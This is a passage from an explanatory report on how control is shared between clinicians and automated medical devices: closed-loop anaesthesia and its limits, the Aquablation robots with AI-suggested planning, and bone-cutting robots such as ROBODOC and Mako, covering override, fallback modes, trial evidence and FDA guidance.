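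Souza and colleagues noted that a clinician who meets a hard limit in the library can reprogram the infusion or stop using the library's safety software. About 4% of the infusions in their study ran without any library limits. Because clinicians can bypass the library, its hard limits are weaker than a maximum built into the pump. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* describes a hospital where six intensive care units always used the library while other departments bypassed it 34% of the time. Some of the limits had proved too restrictive, and the hospital changed them. Staff who repeatedly avoid a limit can therefore influence the committee that sets it, though too late for the patients they are treating at the time.

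Soft limits fit poorly with a closed loop because they rely on a person to confirm the choice. If the controller sent a rate above a soft limit, the pump would have to either wait for the anaesthetist, which would interrupt the loop, or continue without her, which would make the limit meaningless. Rate-change alerts would interrupt it more often, since a controller may change the rate many times an hour. A manufacturer therefore has to decide which of the pump's limits still apply in automatic mode, and whether they stop the drug or only trigger a warning.

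### Closed loop against manual control

The largest recent comparison is a meta-analysis by Felippe and colleagues, published in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in April 2026. According to Eichhorn's *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (2026), it covered 17 trials with 1,898 patients and compared closed-loop control with manual adjustment by anaesthetists. The closed-loop groups spent 17.6% more time within 10 BIS points of the target. They spent less time below 40, which indicates unnecessarily deep anaesthesia, and no more time above 60. Propofol use did not differ.

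Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* gives the main result as about 20 extra minutes near the target in a two-hour operation, which suggests that the 17.6% is a difference in percentage points. It also reports that doctors removed the breathing tube 1.7 minutes sooner on average, which is a small benefit for a patient but might help a busy operating theatre.

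The trials' main measure favours the machine because a controller only follows the BIS target, whereas an anaesthetist also watches blood pressure, the surgery and the patient's movements. An anaesthetist may deliberately keep a patient deeper than the target to avoid any risk of waking during surgery, and the trials count that choice as an error. The trials are convincing evidence that software holds BIS steadier than people do, but much weaker evidence that patients do better as a result.

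The earlier meta-analysis *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration* (Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, 2023) was more cautious, calling closed-loop delivery a research tool with an uncertain balance of risk and benefit. Its abstract, as reproduced by IVTeam, rates the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for most outcomes. Recovery after propofol was 1.3 minutes shorter with closed-loop delivery, close to the later estimate.

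Individual trials mostly show the same pattern. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* reports on 120 children aged 1 to 6, whom researchers assigned to closed-loop or manual control with a target bispectral index of 50. The closed-loop group spent more of the operation with an index between 40 and 60 (p = 0.014) and less of it too lightly anaesthetised (p = 0.010). The software also adjusted propofol more often than the anaesthetists did.

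ACTIVA's results are harder to interpret because the study had no control group. The system kept the depth-of-anaesthesia index of 139 plastic surgery patients between 40 and 60 for a median of 79.4% of the maintenance phase, with no severe adverse events. Two earlier systems had achieved 85% and 88.2% in other groups of patients, yet Schiavo and colleagues wrote that ACTIVA's result compared favourably with theirs. ACTIVA did put patients to sleep faster, in a median of 1.7 minutes against more than 4 with each of the earlier systems.

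Automating the opioid has gone less well. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, a trial in burn surgery, software set the remifentanil dose using a monitor that estimates the body's response to painful stimuli. The BIS was on target only 37% of the time in the automatic group and 43% under standard practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). Patients in both groups were too deeply anaesthetised about half the time.

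### What is on the market

The clearest American approval is for software that controls an inhaled anaesthetic. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2022) records that the agency approved Et Control, which runs on a GE Healthcare anaesthesia machine, on 17 March 2022. The anaesthetist sets target concentrations of oxygen and anaesthetic at the end of each exhaled breath. The software measures every breath and adjusts the gas mixer and the vaporiser, which adds the anaesthetic. FDA approved it for adults and described its actions as "multiple, limited adjustments".

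Et Control leaves more of the decision to the anaesthetist than a BIS-guided system does. It holds the concentration she chose, but she has to judge whether it is enough for the patient. GE Healthcare (2022) claimed to be the only manufacturer with US approval for this kind of control.

Intravenous systems seem to be further from routine use in the United States, where no comparable FDA approval of a propofol loop for general anaesthesia has been found. China has had a commercial design since at least 2015, when Liu, Li and colleagues tested the CONCERT-CL system on 180 patients at three centres (*Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, 2015). Connecting control software to pumps remains a practical obstacle. *New Universal Protocol Could Unleash the Full Potential of Closed-Loop IV Anesthesia* (Anesthesiology News, 2025) describes a prototype language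 that would let the software work with any brand of pump without custom commands for each.

Professional resistance may be a smaller obstacle than it was for SEDASYS. ASA (2022), commenting on FDA's draft guidance, called the operating room a particularly safe environment for closed-loop anaesthesia. An anaesthetist would normally be present there, whereas SEDASYS was meant for use without one.

### FDA's guidance for closed-loop devices

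The FDA published the final guidance in September 2023. It covers devices that control oxygen, blood pressure, insulin and temperature as well as anaesthesia. Its recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from them must meet the legal requirements another way. For much of the engineering detail, the FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for closed-loop controllers that act on the body.

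Several recommendations concern who may decide what. The right-hand column below applies them to the propofol example with invented answers.

| What FDA wants the manufacturer to describe | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| The ranges and increments of the settings a user can change | Target BIS from 40 to 60, in steps of 1 |
| Who will operate the device, and whether technicians or others can configure it | The anaesthetist sets the target, and a hospital technician can lower the maximum rate |
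| Whether the software chooses the target itself | No |
| Criteria for entering automatic mode | Weight entered, good BIS signal, pump connected |
| Information given when automatic mode ends | Reason, current BIS, dose so far |
| Limits on delivery | 0 to 10 mg/kg/h, with a cap on the total dose |

Under FDA's guidance, a manufacturer describes in writing who holds each power, so that a regulator can question the arrangement and a hospital can read about it before buying. FDA does not say who should hold each power. A manufacturer could let the anaesthetist raise the maximum rate or reserve that for its own engineers, and either design could follow the guidance.

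Besides a simple clamp on the dose, FDA suggests that manufacturers consider limiting how fast the delivery rate changes, how far the patient may overshoot the target, and the total dose, including drug that the body has not yet responded to. When a device delivers a drug, the manufacturer should explain how the dosing stays consistent with the drug's label.

FDA also warns that a closed-loop system can hide a patient's decline. If the system is controlling blood pressure with a drug while the patient slowly bleeds, it keeps the pressure normal by giving more and more of the drug, so the low-pressure alarm never sounds. With manual control, a clinician would have noticed the alarm or the need for repeated increases. FDA therefore recommends displaying the device's current and past drug delivery, with alarms where necessary.

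FDA recommends that the labelling include the conditions under which the manufacturer tested the device, the limits on delivery, and the user's responsibilities. If the instructions rely on the user to notice a dangerous situation and step in, FDA wants test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. That request is sensible because people readily trust a machine that usually works. FDA also recommends logging every mode change and clinician intervention, which would help investigators determine who or what changed the dose.

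The guidance gives less detail on machine learning. FDA states that it does not intend to give specific recommendations and advises manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency. It still asks them to describe the model, how they trained it, and how closely the patients in the training and test data resemble those the device will treat. Cole expects future systems to learn each patient's responses during the operation. The guidance would give manufacturers of such controllers little help in showing that the dosing stays safe as it changes.

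### When automatic control stops

The FDA guidance uses the IEC 60601-1-10 definition of a fallback mode, which is the state a device enters when it stops operating because it detects a fault. Choosing that state is difficult in general anaesthesia. Stopping the propofol was usually the safer response with SEDASYS, but a patient under general anaesthesia may also have been given a drug that paralyses the muscles. If the propofol stops, the patient could wake up unable to move or speak, but continuing it at a high rate could lower their blood pressure dangerously.

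If a sensor comes loose, for example, FDA says the device could notify the user and continue the drug at a predetermined rate, without feedback. It should also show how much drug it gave in automatic mode, the recent vital signs, why it switched and how to fix the problem. This fallback mode should not stop the user from taking over safely, and the manufacturer should allow for the time the user needs to react. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any doses given by hand, because otherwise its count of the total dose would be wrong.

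GE Healthcare's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2019), issued three years before the American approval, described a fault in Et Control involving Pause Gas, a function staff use to stop the gas flow briefly. On rare occasions Et Control switched off during the pause, leaving the anaesthetic off and fresh gas flowing at 10 litres a minute, which quickly lowered the concentration of anaesthetic. An anaesthetist who assumed that automatic control had resumed would be watching over a patient who was starting to wake up. Mistaking which mode the machine is in is called mode confusion. She would still have had the right to override the machine, but no reason to use it until she noticed the change.

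## Aquablation: a surgeon draws the cut and a robot makes it

Aquablation removes part of an enlarged prostate with a high-speed jet of salt water. The surgeon uses an ultrasound image to mark the tissue she wants to remove, and a robot then cuts to that plan in a few minutes. Unlike a closed-loop anaesthesia system, the robot follows the plan until it finishes or someone intervenes.

The prostate surrounds the urethra just below the bladder. In many older men it grows and squeezes the urethra, a condition called benign prostatic hyperplasia. The standard operation is transurethral resection of the prostate (TURP), in which the surgeon passes an instrument up the urethra and shaves tissue away by hand with an electrically heated loop. PROCEPT BioRobotics, a Californian company, makes the two Aquablation robots, AquaBeam and its successor HYDROS. The FDA authorised AquaBeam in December 2017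 through its De Novo process, a route for devices with no equivalent already on sale.

### Planning the cut

With the patient under general anaesthetic, the surgeon places an ultrasound probe in the rectum and passes the robot's handpiece up the urethra into the bladder. MacRae and Gilling (2016), in *How I do it*, describe the next steps. An arm attached to the bed locks the handpiece in place. The surgeon draws the small camera inside the handpiece back to just short of the external sphincter, the muscle that holds urine in. She then rotates the jet to marks at three and nine o'clock on the screen, which gives the software the handpiece's orientation relative to the ultrasound picture. In a teaching video, Zorn recommends pressing the foot pedal at this stage to check that the jets appear in those two positions.

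The surgeon plans the cut in two ultrasound views. In the transverse view, a slice across the body, she finds the widest part of the prostate and sets how deep the jet should cut and how wide an arc it should sweep. If there is a middle lobe, she can give it a separate angle and depth. In the sagittal view, which shows the prostate lengthwise, she outlines the cut, keeping it clear of the bladder neck and the verumontanum, a small mound in the urethra where the ejaculatory ducts open. The software turns her markers into a volume of tissue to remove, according to *Prostate Aquablation*, a surgical video.

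Drawing the outline also involves a choice about what matters most to the patient. Cutting more tissue may relieve the blockage better, but cutting near the ejaculatory ducts can harm ejaculation. In *Advancing Urological Care with Aquablation*, Sterious, a urologist and PROCEPT consultant, cites a 2021 study in which men kept better ejaculatory function when the plan spared that area. He advises planning conservatively for patients who are worried about this. A patient's wishes therefore affect what the robot does only if the surgeon asks about them and draws the plan to match.

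### What can change while the jet is running

The planning unit sends the finished plan to a console, which controls the jet, according to FDA's De Novo document, which Innolitics reproduces online. The surgeon presses a foot pedal to start the cut and watches it on live ultrasound, while the planning unit shows progress and any warnings. Buttons on the motor unit let her raise or lower the pump's power. This changes the flow rate, so the jet cuts deeper or shallower without her having to redraw the plan.

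Sterious tells other doctors that the plan is not "set in stone" and that the surgeon can adjust it while the robot is cutting. The FDA's description covers the power buttons but not redrawing the outline during a cut, so the evidence for such changes is mainly his account.

| Part of the operation | Before the cut | During the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and angle | Surgeon sets them, up to the device's maximum | Surgeon can revise them for uncut tissue, according to Sterious |
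| Outline along the prostate | Surgeon draws it | Surgeon can revise the uncut part, according to Sterious |
| Path of the jet | Software calculates it from the plan | Motors carry it out |
| Pump power | Follows from the planned depth | Surgeon raises or lowers it with buttons |
| Starting and stopping | Surgeon authorises the plan | Surgeon can stop the jet |

After the first pass, the surgeon can finish or start another. A pass takes four to five minutes and most operations need two, according to BackTable, a medical podcast. The pause between passes is probably the best time to revise the plan, because the surgeon can examine the result without having to react to a moving jet.

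### Limits the device enforces

The surgeon cannot make the robot sweep an arc wider than 225 degrees or cut deeper than 24.3 mm. Each pass therefore leaves at least 135 degrees of the circle around the handpiece uncut.

Surgeons can partly work around the depth limit without changing the software. MacRae and Gilling explain that pressing upwards with the ultrasound probe compresses the prostate, which allows a deeper cut by bringing more of the prostate within the jet's maximum reach.

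Two other safeguards depend on the surgeon's preparation. The jet cuts only in front of the camera, which protects the external sphincter as long as the camera is in the right place. The software steers the jet to either side of the verumontanum once the surgeon has marked it. If she marks the wrong spot, the robot will avoid that spot and may cut the tissue she meant to protect.

On AquaBeam, the surgeon could change the default orientation of the protection zone around the verumontanum in the transverse view. On HYDROS, the manufacturer, PROCEPT, has fixed that orientation, though the surgeon can still change the zone's length in the sagittal view. PROCEPT lists the difference in its application summary for HYDROS, reproduced by Innolitics, but gives no reason for it. A fixed orientation prevents one kind of planning mistake, but it also rules out an adjustment that might help a patient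 with unusual anatomy.

To show that AquaBeam cuts where planned, PROCEPT measured the jet's movements on a test bench, cut potatoes as a substitute for tissue and treated eight beagles. The dogs had no damage to the tissue next to the cut. These tests are good evidence that the robot follows a plan accurately, whether or not the plan is good.

### FirstAssist AI: editing a plan the software has started

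The FDA cleared HYDROS on 20 August 2024 through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The main addition for planning was FirstAssist AI, an optional feature that interprets the ultrasound images.

In the transverse view, FirstAssist AI shows the position of the handpiece's nozzle and the prostate's boundary. In the sagittal view, it places four landmarks: the start of treatment, the bladder neck, the middle of the prostate and the end of treatment. The surgeon can move any of them. On the original HYDROS, she had to authorise the plan on her own touchscreen. Support staff had a second screen but could not authorise the plan from it.

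The bladder neck is an anatomical landmark that software can locate correctly or incorrectly. Marking the start and end of treatment also involves deciding how much to cut, so two good surgeons might place those points differently on the same scan.

PROCEPT makes a broader claim on its product page, *The Next-Generation, AI-Powered, Robotic Platform For Aquablation Therapy*, that the software can "suggest an optimal treatment plan for each patient", but does not explain there what makes a plan optimal. Urology Times (2024) reported that PROCEPT built FirstAssist AI on data from more than 50,000 Aquablation procedures. If the model learned mainly from where surgeons had put their markers, its suggestions reflect common practice. To learn which plans worked best, it would also need data on how each patient fared afterwards.

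With FirstAssist AI, the surgeon edits and approves a suggested plan instead of drawing one. This may save time and help surgeons who are new to reading prostate ultrasound. But a surgeon can approve a suggested marker without looking as carefully as she must to find the bladder neck and place the marker herself. Experiments in other settings suggest that people sometimes accept wrong suggestions.

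Chad DeRosa, a Colorado urologist who estimated he had done 50 HYDROS procedures, described the AI as an assistant and said the surgeon "has the ultimate call" on the planning and the procedure (UCHealth, *AI contributes to innovative aquablation treatment for enlarged prostate*, 2026). He is right that the surgeon has the authority, but his description leaves out how often surgeons change the AI's suggestions.

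Lee and colleagues put AquaBeam at level 2 in their count of surgical robots. The count ended before HYDROS reached the market. When FirstAssist AI is on, HYDROS generates part of the plan from a scan and the surgeon may revise it, which is close to their definition of level 3. HYDROS is at level 2 when the feature is off.

### How PROCEPT tested the suggestions

The FDA cleared a revised HYDROS (K251082) on 10 October 2025. According to PROCEPT's summary, reproduced by Innolitics, the new version has an updated AI model that identifies the same landmarks. The surgeon can still authorise the plan on the touchscreen, but can now also use a button on the motor unit, as on AquaBeam. The maximum angle and depth and the rules for the protection zone did not change.

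The summary contains little about how well the model works. PROCEPT lists three FDA guidance documents on machine learning and computer-assisted detection, and gives the result as "Pass". It does not state how many scans it used, how far the suggested landmarks fell from an expert's, or whether the new model was more accurate than the old one. The company tested the design of the whole system in simulated operations and on cadavers. FDA may have seen more detailed results in the full application, but a surgeon can't tell from the summary how large an error to expect.

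Neither HYDROS summary reports how often surgeons alter the suggested landmarks. PROCEPT may be able to find out, since some hospitals connect the machine to the company's cloud service. A low rate of changes could mean either that the software is accurate or that surgeons aren't checking it.

The summaries also don't mention any way to store an individual surgeon's preferences. A surgeon who always ends the cut a few millimetres earlier than the software suggests apparently has to move the marker again for every patient. The suggestion draws instead on the habits of the many surgeons whose operations went into the training data.

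The first clinical comparison is of little help in judging the AI. Urology Times' *Ravi Munver, MD, highlights study of first- and second-generation Aquablation systems* (2026) describes a study that matched 46 AquaBeam patients with 46 HYDROS patients by age, prostate size and other characteristics. Complications, blood loss and operating time did not differ significantly. Six months later, the median symptom score (lower is better) was 5 with HYDROS and 8 with AquaBeam, but this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.12).

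The only significant difference was that the second pass took about 20 seconds longer with HYDROS, a median of 3.35 minutes against 3.02 with AquaBeam. Munver thought surgeons took longer because better images and AI planning gave them the confidence to remove tissue more thoroughly. That is possible, but the researchers tested several outcomes, and one could easily differ by chance. HYDROS also has a new ultrasound system and camera, so researchers would have to compare HYDROS operations with FirstAssist AI on and off to isolate its effect.

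### The WATER trial

FDA based its 2017 decision largely on WATER, a trial that PROCEPT designed and ran. The trial randomly assigned 181 men to Aquablation or TURP in a ratio of about two to one. All had moderate to severe symptoms, and the trial was open to men with prostates weighing 30 to 80 g. The surgeons knew which operation they were doing, but the separate team that saw the patients after they left hospital did not know which one they had had.

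Symptoms are measured with the International Prostate Symptom Score, which runs from 0 to 35, and higher scores mean worse symptoms. The trial counted persistent grade 1 complications and all complications of grade 2 or higher on the Clavien-Dindo scale, which grades surgical complications by the treatment they need.

| Result | Aquablation | TURP |
|---|---|---|
| Men treated | 116 | 65 |
| Complications within 3 months | 25.0% | 40.0% |
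| Men with a grade 2 complication | 16.4% | 16.9% |
| Persistent retrograde ejaculation within 6 months, among sexually active men | 11.3% | 36.4% |
| Mean symptom score before surgery | 22.9 | 22.2 |
| Mean symptom score at 6 months | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Mean time spent cutting, minutes | 3.9 | 27.4 |
| Mean length of procedure, minutes | 32.8 | 35.5 |

Aquablation relieved symptoms about as well as TURP. The average improvement was 1.8 points greater than with TURP (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 4.0), enough to show that aquablation was not meaningfully worse. The complication rate was 15 percentage points lower (interval 1.0 to 29.2), mostly because there were fewer cases of retrograde ejaculation, in which semen enters the bladder instead of leaving the body.

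The trial compares two operations, so it cannot isolate the effect of dividing authority between surgeon and machine. Aquablation differs from TURP because it uses water instead of heat, is planned on ultrasound, deliberately spares the tissue around the verumontanum, and lets a robot make the cut. Any of these differences could explain the better result for ejaculation. To learn what the robot contributed, researchers would need to compare it with a surgeon who aims the same jet by hand and follows the same plan. WATER also took place years before FirstAssist AI, so it provides no evidence about plans suggested by software.

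The timings show how automation changes the surgeon's work. The two procedures lasted about as long, but cutting took up about three-quarters of a TURP and only an eighth of an Aquablation procedure. In TURP the surgeon can decide how much to remove with each stroke of the loop. In Aquablation she makes most of those decisions before the jet starts, when she is under no time pressure but has not yet cut any tissue she could learn from.

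There is some evidence that robotic cutting makes the result depend less on the surgeon's manual skill. *Reproducibility of Aquablation outcomes across surgeon experience levels* compared eight trials and found very similar improvements in symptoms whether or not the surgeons were experienced. It did not test the differences statistically, and urine flow may have improved more with experienced surgeons. The paper cites an estimate that surgeons need 38 cases to become proficient at Aquablation, compared with 50 for TURP. Since the robot does the cutting, much of what they learn is presumably how to position the equipment and plan the cut.

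Berjaoui, Nguyen and colleagues report in *WATER versus WATER II 5‐year update* that the benefits lasted five years in both ordinary and large prostates. Several of them had consulted for PROCEPT.

### Bleeding after the robot has finished

Unlike a hot loop, water does not seal blood vessels as it cuts, so the surgeon has to control the bleeding separately. In 2016, MacRae and Gilling preferred to inflate a catheter balloon inside the cavity to press on the bleeding tissue. They believed this made cautery, which seals vessels with heat, unnecessary.

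Experience with larger prostates changed that advice. In WATER II, a later study of about 100 men with prostates of 80 to 150 g, surgeons relied on pulling the catheter tight, and Sterious reported that 8 to 9% of patients needed a blood transfusion. He had a similar rate in his own early cases with the same method. A review of about 800 operations then linked strong catheter traction to more transfusions. In a later series of more than 2,000 operations, surgeons used lighter traction and cauterised the bladder neck, and fewer than 1% of patients needed a transfusion.

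These figures come from a talk by a company consultant and may be imprecise. For example, he put the transfusion rate in the first WATER trial at 5 to 6%, but the FDA recorded one transfusion among 116 Aquablation patients. However, other sources, including BackTable and the review *Minimally invasive treatments for benign prostatic hyperplasia*, also describe cautery as part of the current technique.

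If the surgeon stops the robot, the jet stops cutting, but the vessels it has already opened keep bleeding. The plan doesn't cover this bleeding and the robot doesn't treat it, so someone who can cauterise by hand has to be in the room.

There is little evidence on injuries from bad plans or late stops. PROCEPT's *Safety Information* lists incontinence and perforation of the bladder, rectum or prostate capsule among the possible harms, but the list does not show how often they happen or why. In WATER, one man in each group had urethral damage within three months. PROCEPT stated in its 2024 summary that AquaBeam had never had a design-related recall, and said the same of HYDROS in its 2025 summary. That is mildly reassuring, but a planning error would not necessarily lead to a recall, because the machine would have worked as designed.

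### Training surgeons to stop the cut

When FDA authorised AquaBeam, it also wrote rules for every later device of the same type. One requires physician training that includes "information on how to override or stop resection". HYDROS falls under the same regulation, so the requirement applies to it too. FDA does not define "override" in the rule or set a maximum time between the surgeon's command and the end of the cut.

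PROCEPT's training programme, as FDA described it in 2017, began with a review of the system and the procedure. Surgeons then practised planning on a simulator and did simulated cases on a cadaver or similar model. Finally, an experienced surgeon or company trainer supervised them until they were proficient.

It makes sense to train surgeons in how to stop the machine, because it cuts for only a few minutes and a surgeon who has to search for the right control could lose much of the time she has to prevent harm. But this training only helps if she recognises that something is wrong, which takes practice reading the ultrasound picture while tissue and water are moving through it.

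Stopping Aquablation, however promptly, only prevents further damage, because the surgeon cannot put back tissue that the jet has removed. With SEDASYS, by contrast, stopping the infusion was often part of the remedy, since propofol wears off.

As a rough example, suppose the jet moves steadily along 40 mm of prostate in four minutes, or 10 mm a minute. If the handpiece slips and the surgeon stops the jet within three seconds, it will have advanced at most half a millimetre. If instead the handpiece is in the right place but the planned depth is 3 mm too great, the robot follows the plan and nothing looks obviously wrong. If the surgeon notices after a minute, the jet has already cut 10 mm of the prostate's length too deeply. She can correct the plan for the remaining 30 mm, but not for the part already cut.

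Cutting too little is much easier to fix than cutting too much, since the surgeon can make another pass or remove the remaining tissue by hand. That is a good reason to plan a cautious first pass when the edge of the prostate is hard to see. The surgeon may also need to finish the operation herself if she has to stop the robot halfway. These possibilities help explain why PROCEPT specifies that HYDROS users should be urologists trained in operations such as TURP.

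## Bone-cutting robots: the surgeon's plan and the boundary around it

To fit an artificial hip or knee, a surgeon has to cut the bone to match the implant. Robots divide this work with the surgeon in two ways. ROBODOC, later renamed TSolution One, mills the bone itself while the surgeon stands by with a stop button. With Stryker's Mako, the surgeon moves the saw, and a robotic arm resists when the blade reaches a boundary taken from the plan. Both designs rely on bone keeping its shape between the scan and the operation, so that the plan drawn on the scan still fits the patient.

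### ROBODOC mills the planned shape

Surgeons first used ROBODOC on patients in 1992. It was renamed TSolution-One in 2014, when its manufacturer became THINK Surgical. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes how a team at Singapore General Hospital uses it to replace a knee.

The surgeon loads a CT scan of the leg into planning software, chooses an implant and places a virtual copy of it on a model of the patient's bones. This takes 15 to 20 minutes. The software holds data on implants from several manufacturers, so she can keep using the type she prefers.

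The Singapore team produces each plan by applying the same set of preferences to the patient's scan. The centres of the hip, knee and ankle should lie on a straight line. The slope of the cut across the shin bone follows the implant maker's guide, and the thigh component lies parallel to a line between two bony points, one on either side of the knee.

In the operating theatre, the team fixes the leg in a holder. The surgeon puts pins through the thigh bone and the shin bone and fastens the pins to a frame on the robot. She then touches landmarks on each bone with a probe, and the software fits those points to the scan. This step, called registration, gives the robot the position of each bone and therefore of every planned cut.

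The surgeon starts the robot, which makes all the cuts in both bones with a rotating cutter. She can interrupt it with a manual override button. Afterwards she balances the ligaments, checks the implant's fit and cements it in place by hand.

The button matters because the robot cannot distinguish bone from tendon. It cuts whatever lies in the planned space, so the surgeon has to hold soft tissue out of the way or stop the machine. She can stop the robot, but she has much less power to change what it does. Liow and colleagues wanted future versions to let surgeons modify the plan when something unexpected happens, and complained that the robot's lack of versatility during surgery forced teams to abandon it. They also needed an employee of THINK, the manufacturer, in the room to control the robot, give technical help and correct errors about its working range, so the surgeon depended on the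 company's staff to keep the robot going while she remained responsible for the patient.

### When the bone moves

Registration is valid only while the bone stays in the same position. ROBODOC therefore has a bone motion monitor, a sensor attached to the bone that should stop the cutter if the bone shifts.

Rhyu, Chun and colleagues (2012), in *Unexpected fenestration of the lateral femoral cortex during robot-assisted THA*, report that a robot cut a hole of about 1.5 by 8 cm through the outer side of a 73-year-old woman's thigh bone during a hip replacement. Calibration, registration and verification had all gone normally. The surgeons stopped the robot near the end of the milling, when they noticed that the sound had changed. They repaired the hole with a longer implant stem, bone from the removed femoral head and wires around the shaft.

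The team found afterwards that the motion monitor had been less than 5 mm from the clamp holding the bone. To see whether this mattered, they clamped a model femur to the robot and moved the femur's far end until the robot stopped. They repeated this with the monitor at six distances from the clamp.

| Distance from clamp to monitor | Movement before the robot stopped |
|---|---|
| 1 cm | 45.3 mm |
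| 2 cm | 39.3 mm |
| 3 cm | 25.3 mm |
| 4 cm | 18.7 mm |
| 5 cm | 15.7 mm |
| 6 cm | 16.7 mm |

The reason is that the bone acts roughly like a lever. If it pivots at the clamp, a point close to the clamp hardly moves even when the far end swings several centimetres. Rhyu and colleagues concluded that the monitor should sit at least 5 cm from the clamp for the robot to detect more than 2 mm of movement at the tip of the implant stem. The manufacturer's technical guide did not mention this.

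The evidence is one accident and a bench test with three repetitions, which show how this failure can happen but not how often it causes harm. Still, it is a good example of a safety limit that depends on how staff set up the machine. The designers intended the cutter to stop when the bone moved, but whoever attached the sensor in effect relaxed that limit, although no one in the room had chosen to do so.

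### Finishing by hand

A surgeon who abandons the robot must finish the operation with ordinary instruments. In one series of 100 planned ROBODOC operations, teams abandoned the robot in 22, nearly all of them knee replacements. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty*, a systematic review, groups these cases by when the team abandoned the robot.

| Stage at which the team abandoned the robot | Cases |
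|---|---|
| During planning | 2 |
| After anaesthesia, before the first incision | 5 |
| After exposing the joint, before milling | 5 |
| After milling began | 10 |

Stopping during planning does the patient little harm, but stopping after milling has begun leaves the bone partly shaped, and the surgeon has to fit her remaining cuts to those the robot has already made.

Liow and colleagues abandoned the robot in 10% of their patients. They reported that 3.2% needed early revision surgery because of technical errors that followed abandonment. In one patient, the shin component ended up too far towards the outer side of the knee, and surgeons had to revise it 20 months later. The percentages fit a group of about 31 patients, so 3.2% would be one person and the rate is very uncertain. The case still shows that a manual override can lead to a second problem.

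Surgeons convert some robotic operations to manual ones because the robot's designers did not allow for the patient's anatomy. *Mid-to Long-Term Survival of Total Knee Arthroplasty in Hemophilic Arthropathy* describes ten abandoned robotic operations in patients whose joints were damaged by repeated bleeding. In six, the bone was so deformed that it lacked the landmarks needed for registration. In the other four, the tendon below the kneecap got in the way of the cutter. A surgeon using a hand saw can work around both problems by eye.

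An American study had more favourable results. According to the FDA's summary, which Innolitics reproduces, none of the 115 patients had any of the seven complications that the investigators had defined in advance. The study had no control group, so it compared its results with published figures for manual surgery.

Reports from hip surgery suggest that equipment problems often interrupt robotic operations. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* examined 521 reports to the FDA from 2017 to 2021. Surgeons converted to manual technique in 71 of them, and 146 recorded a delay, averaging 18 minutes. The most common problem was hardware failure during the operation, particularly broken handles or platforms used to hammer the implant into place. Because people file reports when operations go wrong, these numbers do not show what share of all robotic operations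 end in conversion.

### The German ROBODOC case

German hospitals began using ROBODOC in the 1990s, and one patient's claim reached the Bundesgerichtshof, the country's highest civil court. *VI ZR 323/04* (2006) concerns a woman who received an artificial hip in September 1995, in an operation lasting five and a half hours. The implant went exactly where intended, but she suffered sciatic nerve damage and has had trouble with her leg and foot since.

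She argued that the treatment was faulty and that the doctors had not told her enough about it. The court rejected the first argument. Doctors may use a new method if they responsibly compare its expected benefits and its known or suspected drawbacks with those of standard treatment, and the comparison justifies using it. The lower court had found that the robotic method was not inferior to manual surgery and that the clinic had a specially trained team. The injury did not prove a mistake during the operation either, because an expert had testified that surgeons cannot always avoid overstretching the nerve when they insert a new hip socket.

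Her second argument was stronger. The Bundesgerichtshof held that choosing the method is primarily the doctor's job, but that the doctor must tell the patient about an alternative of equal value if its risks or chances of success differ. If the method is new, the doctor must also warn plainly that it may carry unknown risks. Her doctors had told her the method was new but had not given her this warning.

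She still lost the case. Before the operation, doctors had told her that it could injure a nerve, and she had consented. They had been describing the conventional operation, but the same risk was the one that occurred. The court held that she could not claim damages for a risk she had accepted merely because the doctors had failed to mention others.

The outcome might have been different if the robot had injured her in a way no one had described. As it was, the judges did not have to decide who is liable when a robot cuts in the wrong place. Their decision was mainly about the choice between cutting by robot and cutting by hand, and it gave the patient a say in that choice, which surgical plans and override buttons do not.

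By then there were also clinical reasons for caution, since an operation can go worse overall even when a robot places the implant accurately. In a trial by Honl and colleagues (2003), 18% of patients with a ROBODOC hip had a dislocation, compared with 4% of those whose surgeons had prepared the bone by hand. Surgeons revised 15% of the robotic hips and 3% of the manual ones. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, the review that reports these figures, also includes other studies of robotic hips that found few or no dislocations.

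### Mako keeps the surgeon's hand on the saw

Like ROBODOC, Mako starts from a CT scan and a plan, but with Mako the surgeon does the cutting. She pins trackers to the bones for a camera to follow. After registration, she guides a saw mounted on the robotic arm. FDA describes the system as assisting her with "software defined spatial boundaries". According to the summary reproduced by Innolitics, the arm works by "passively constraining" how she prepares the bone. The knee version was most recently cleared on 25 February 2026 (FDA, 2026).

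A simple boundary of this kind behaves like a spring that the saw meets only at the edge of the permitted space. Let *d* be how far the blade has gone past the boundary, and let *k* be the stiffness of the spring. The arm pushes back with a force *F*:

*F* = 0 if *d* ≤ 0

*F* = *k* × *d* if *d* > 0

Inside the boundary, the arm offers no resistance and the surgeon can cut in any order she likes. Beyond it, the arm pushes back harder with each millimetre. If she pushes with a steady force *H*, the blade stops where the arm's resistance equals *H*, at a distance *d* = *H* / *k* past the boundary, where *k* is the boundary's stiffness. In real systems, the motors have a maximum force, and the manufacturer may also design the system to cut power to the saw once the blade crosses the boundary.

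Suppose a surgeon plans to remove 9 mm from the end of the thigh bone, and the robot's arm has a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre (both numbers are invented).

| Position of the blade | Force from the arm |
|---|---|
| 2 mm before the boundary | 0 N |
| At the boundary | 0 N |
| 0.5 mm past it | 10 N |
| 1.5 mm past it | 30 N |

If the surgeon leans on the saw with 30 newtons, about the weight of a 3 kg bag, she can cut 1.5 mm too deep. Doubling the stiffness would halve that error. The boundary is therefore somewhere between a hard limit and a soft one, because she can go slightly past it without confirmation but cannot go much further while the arm is working properly.

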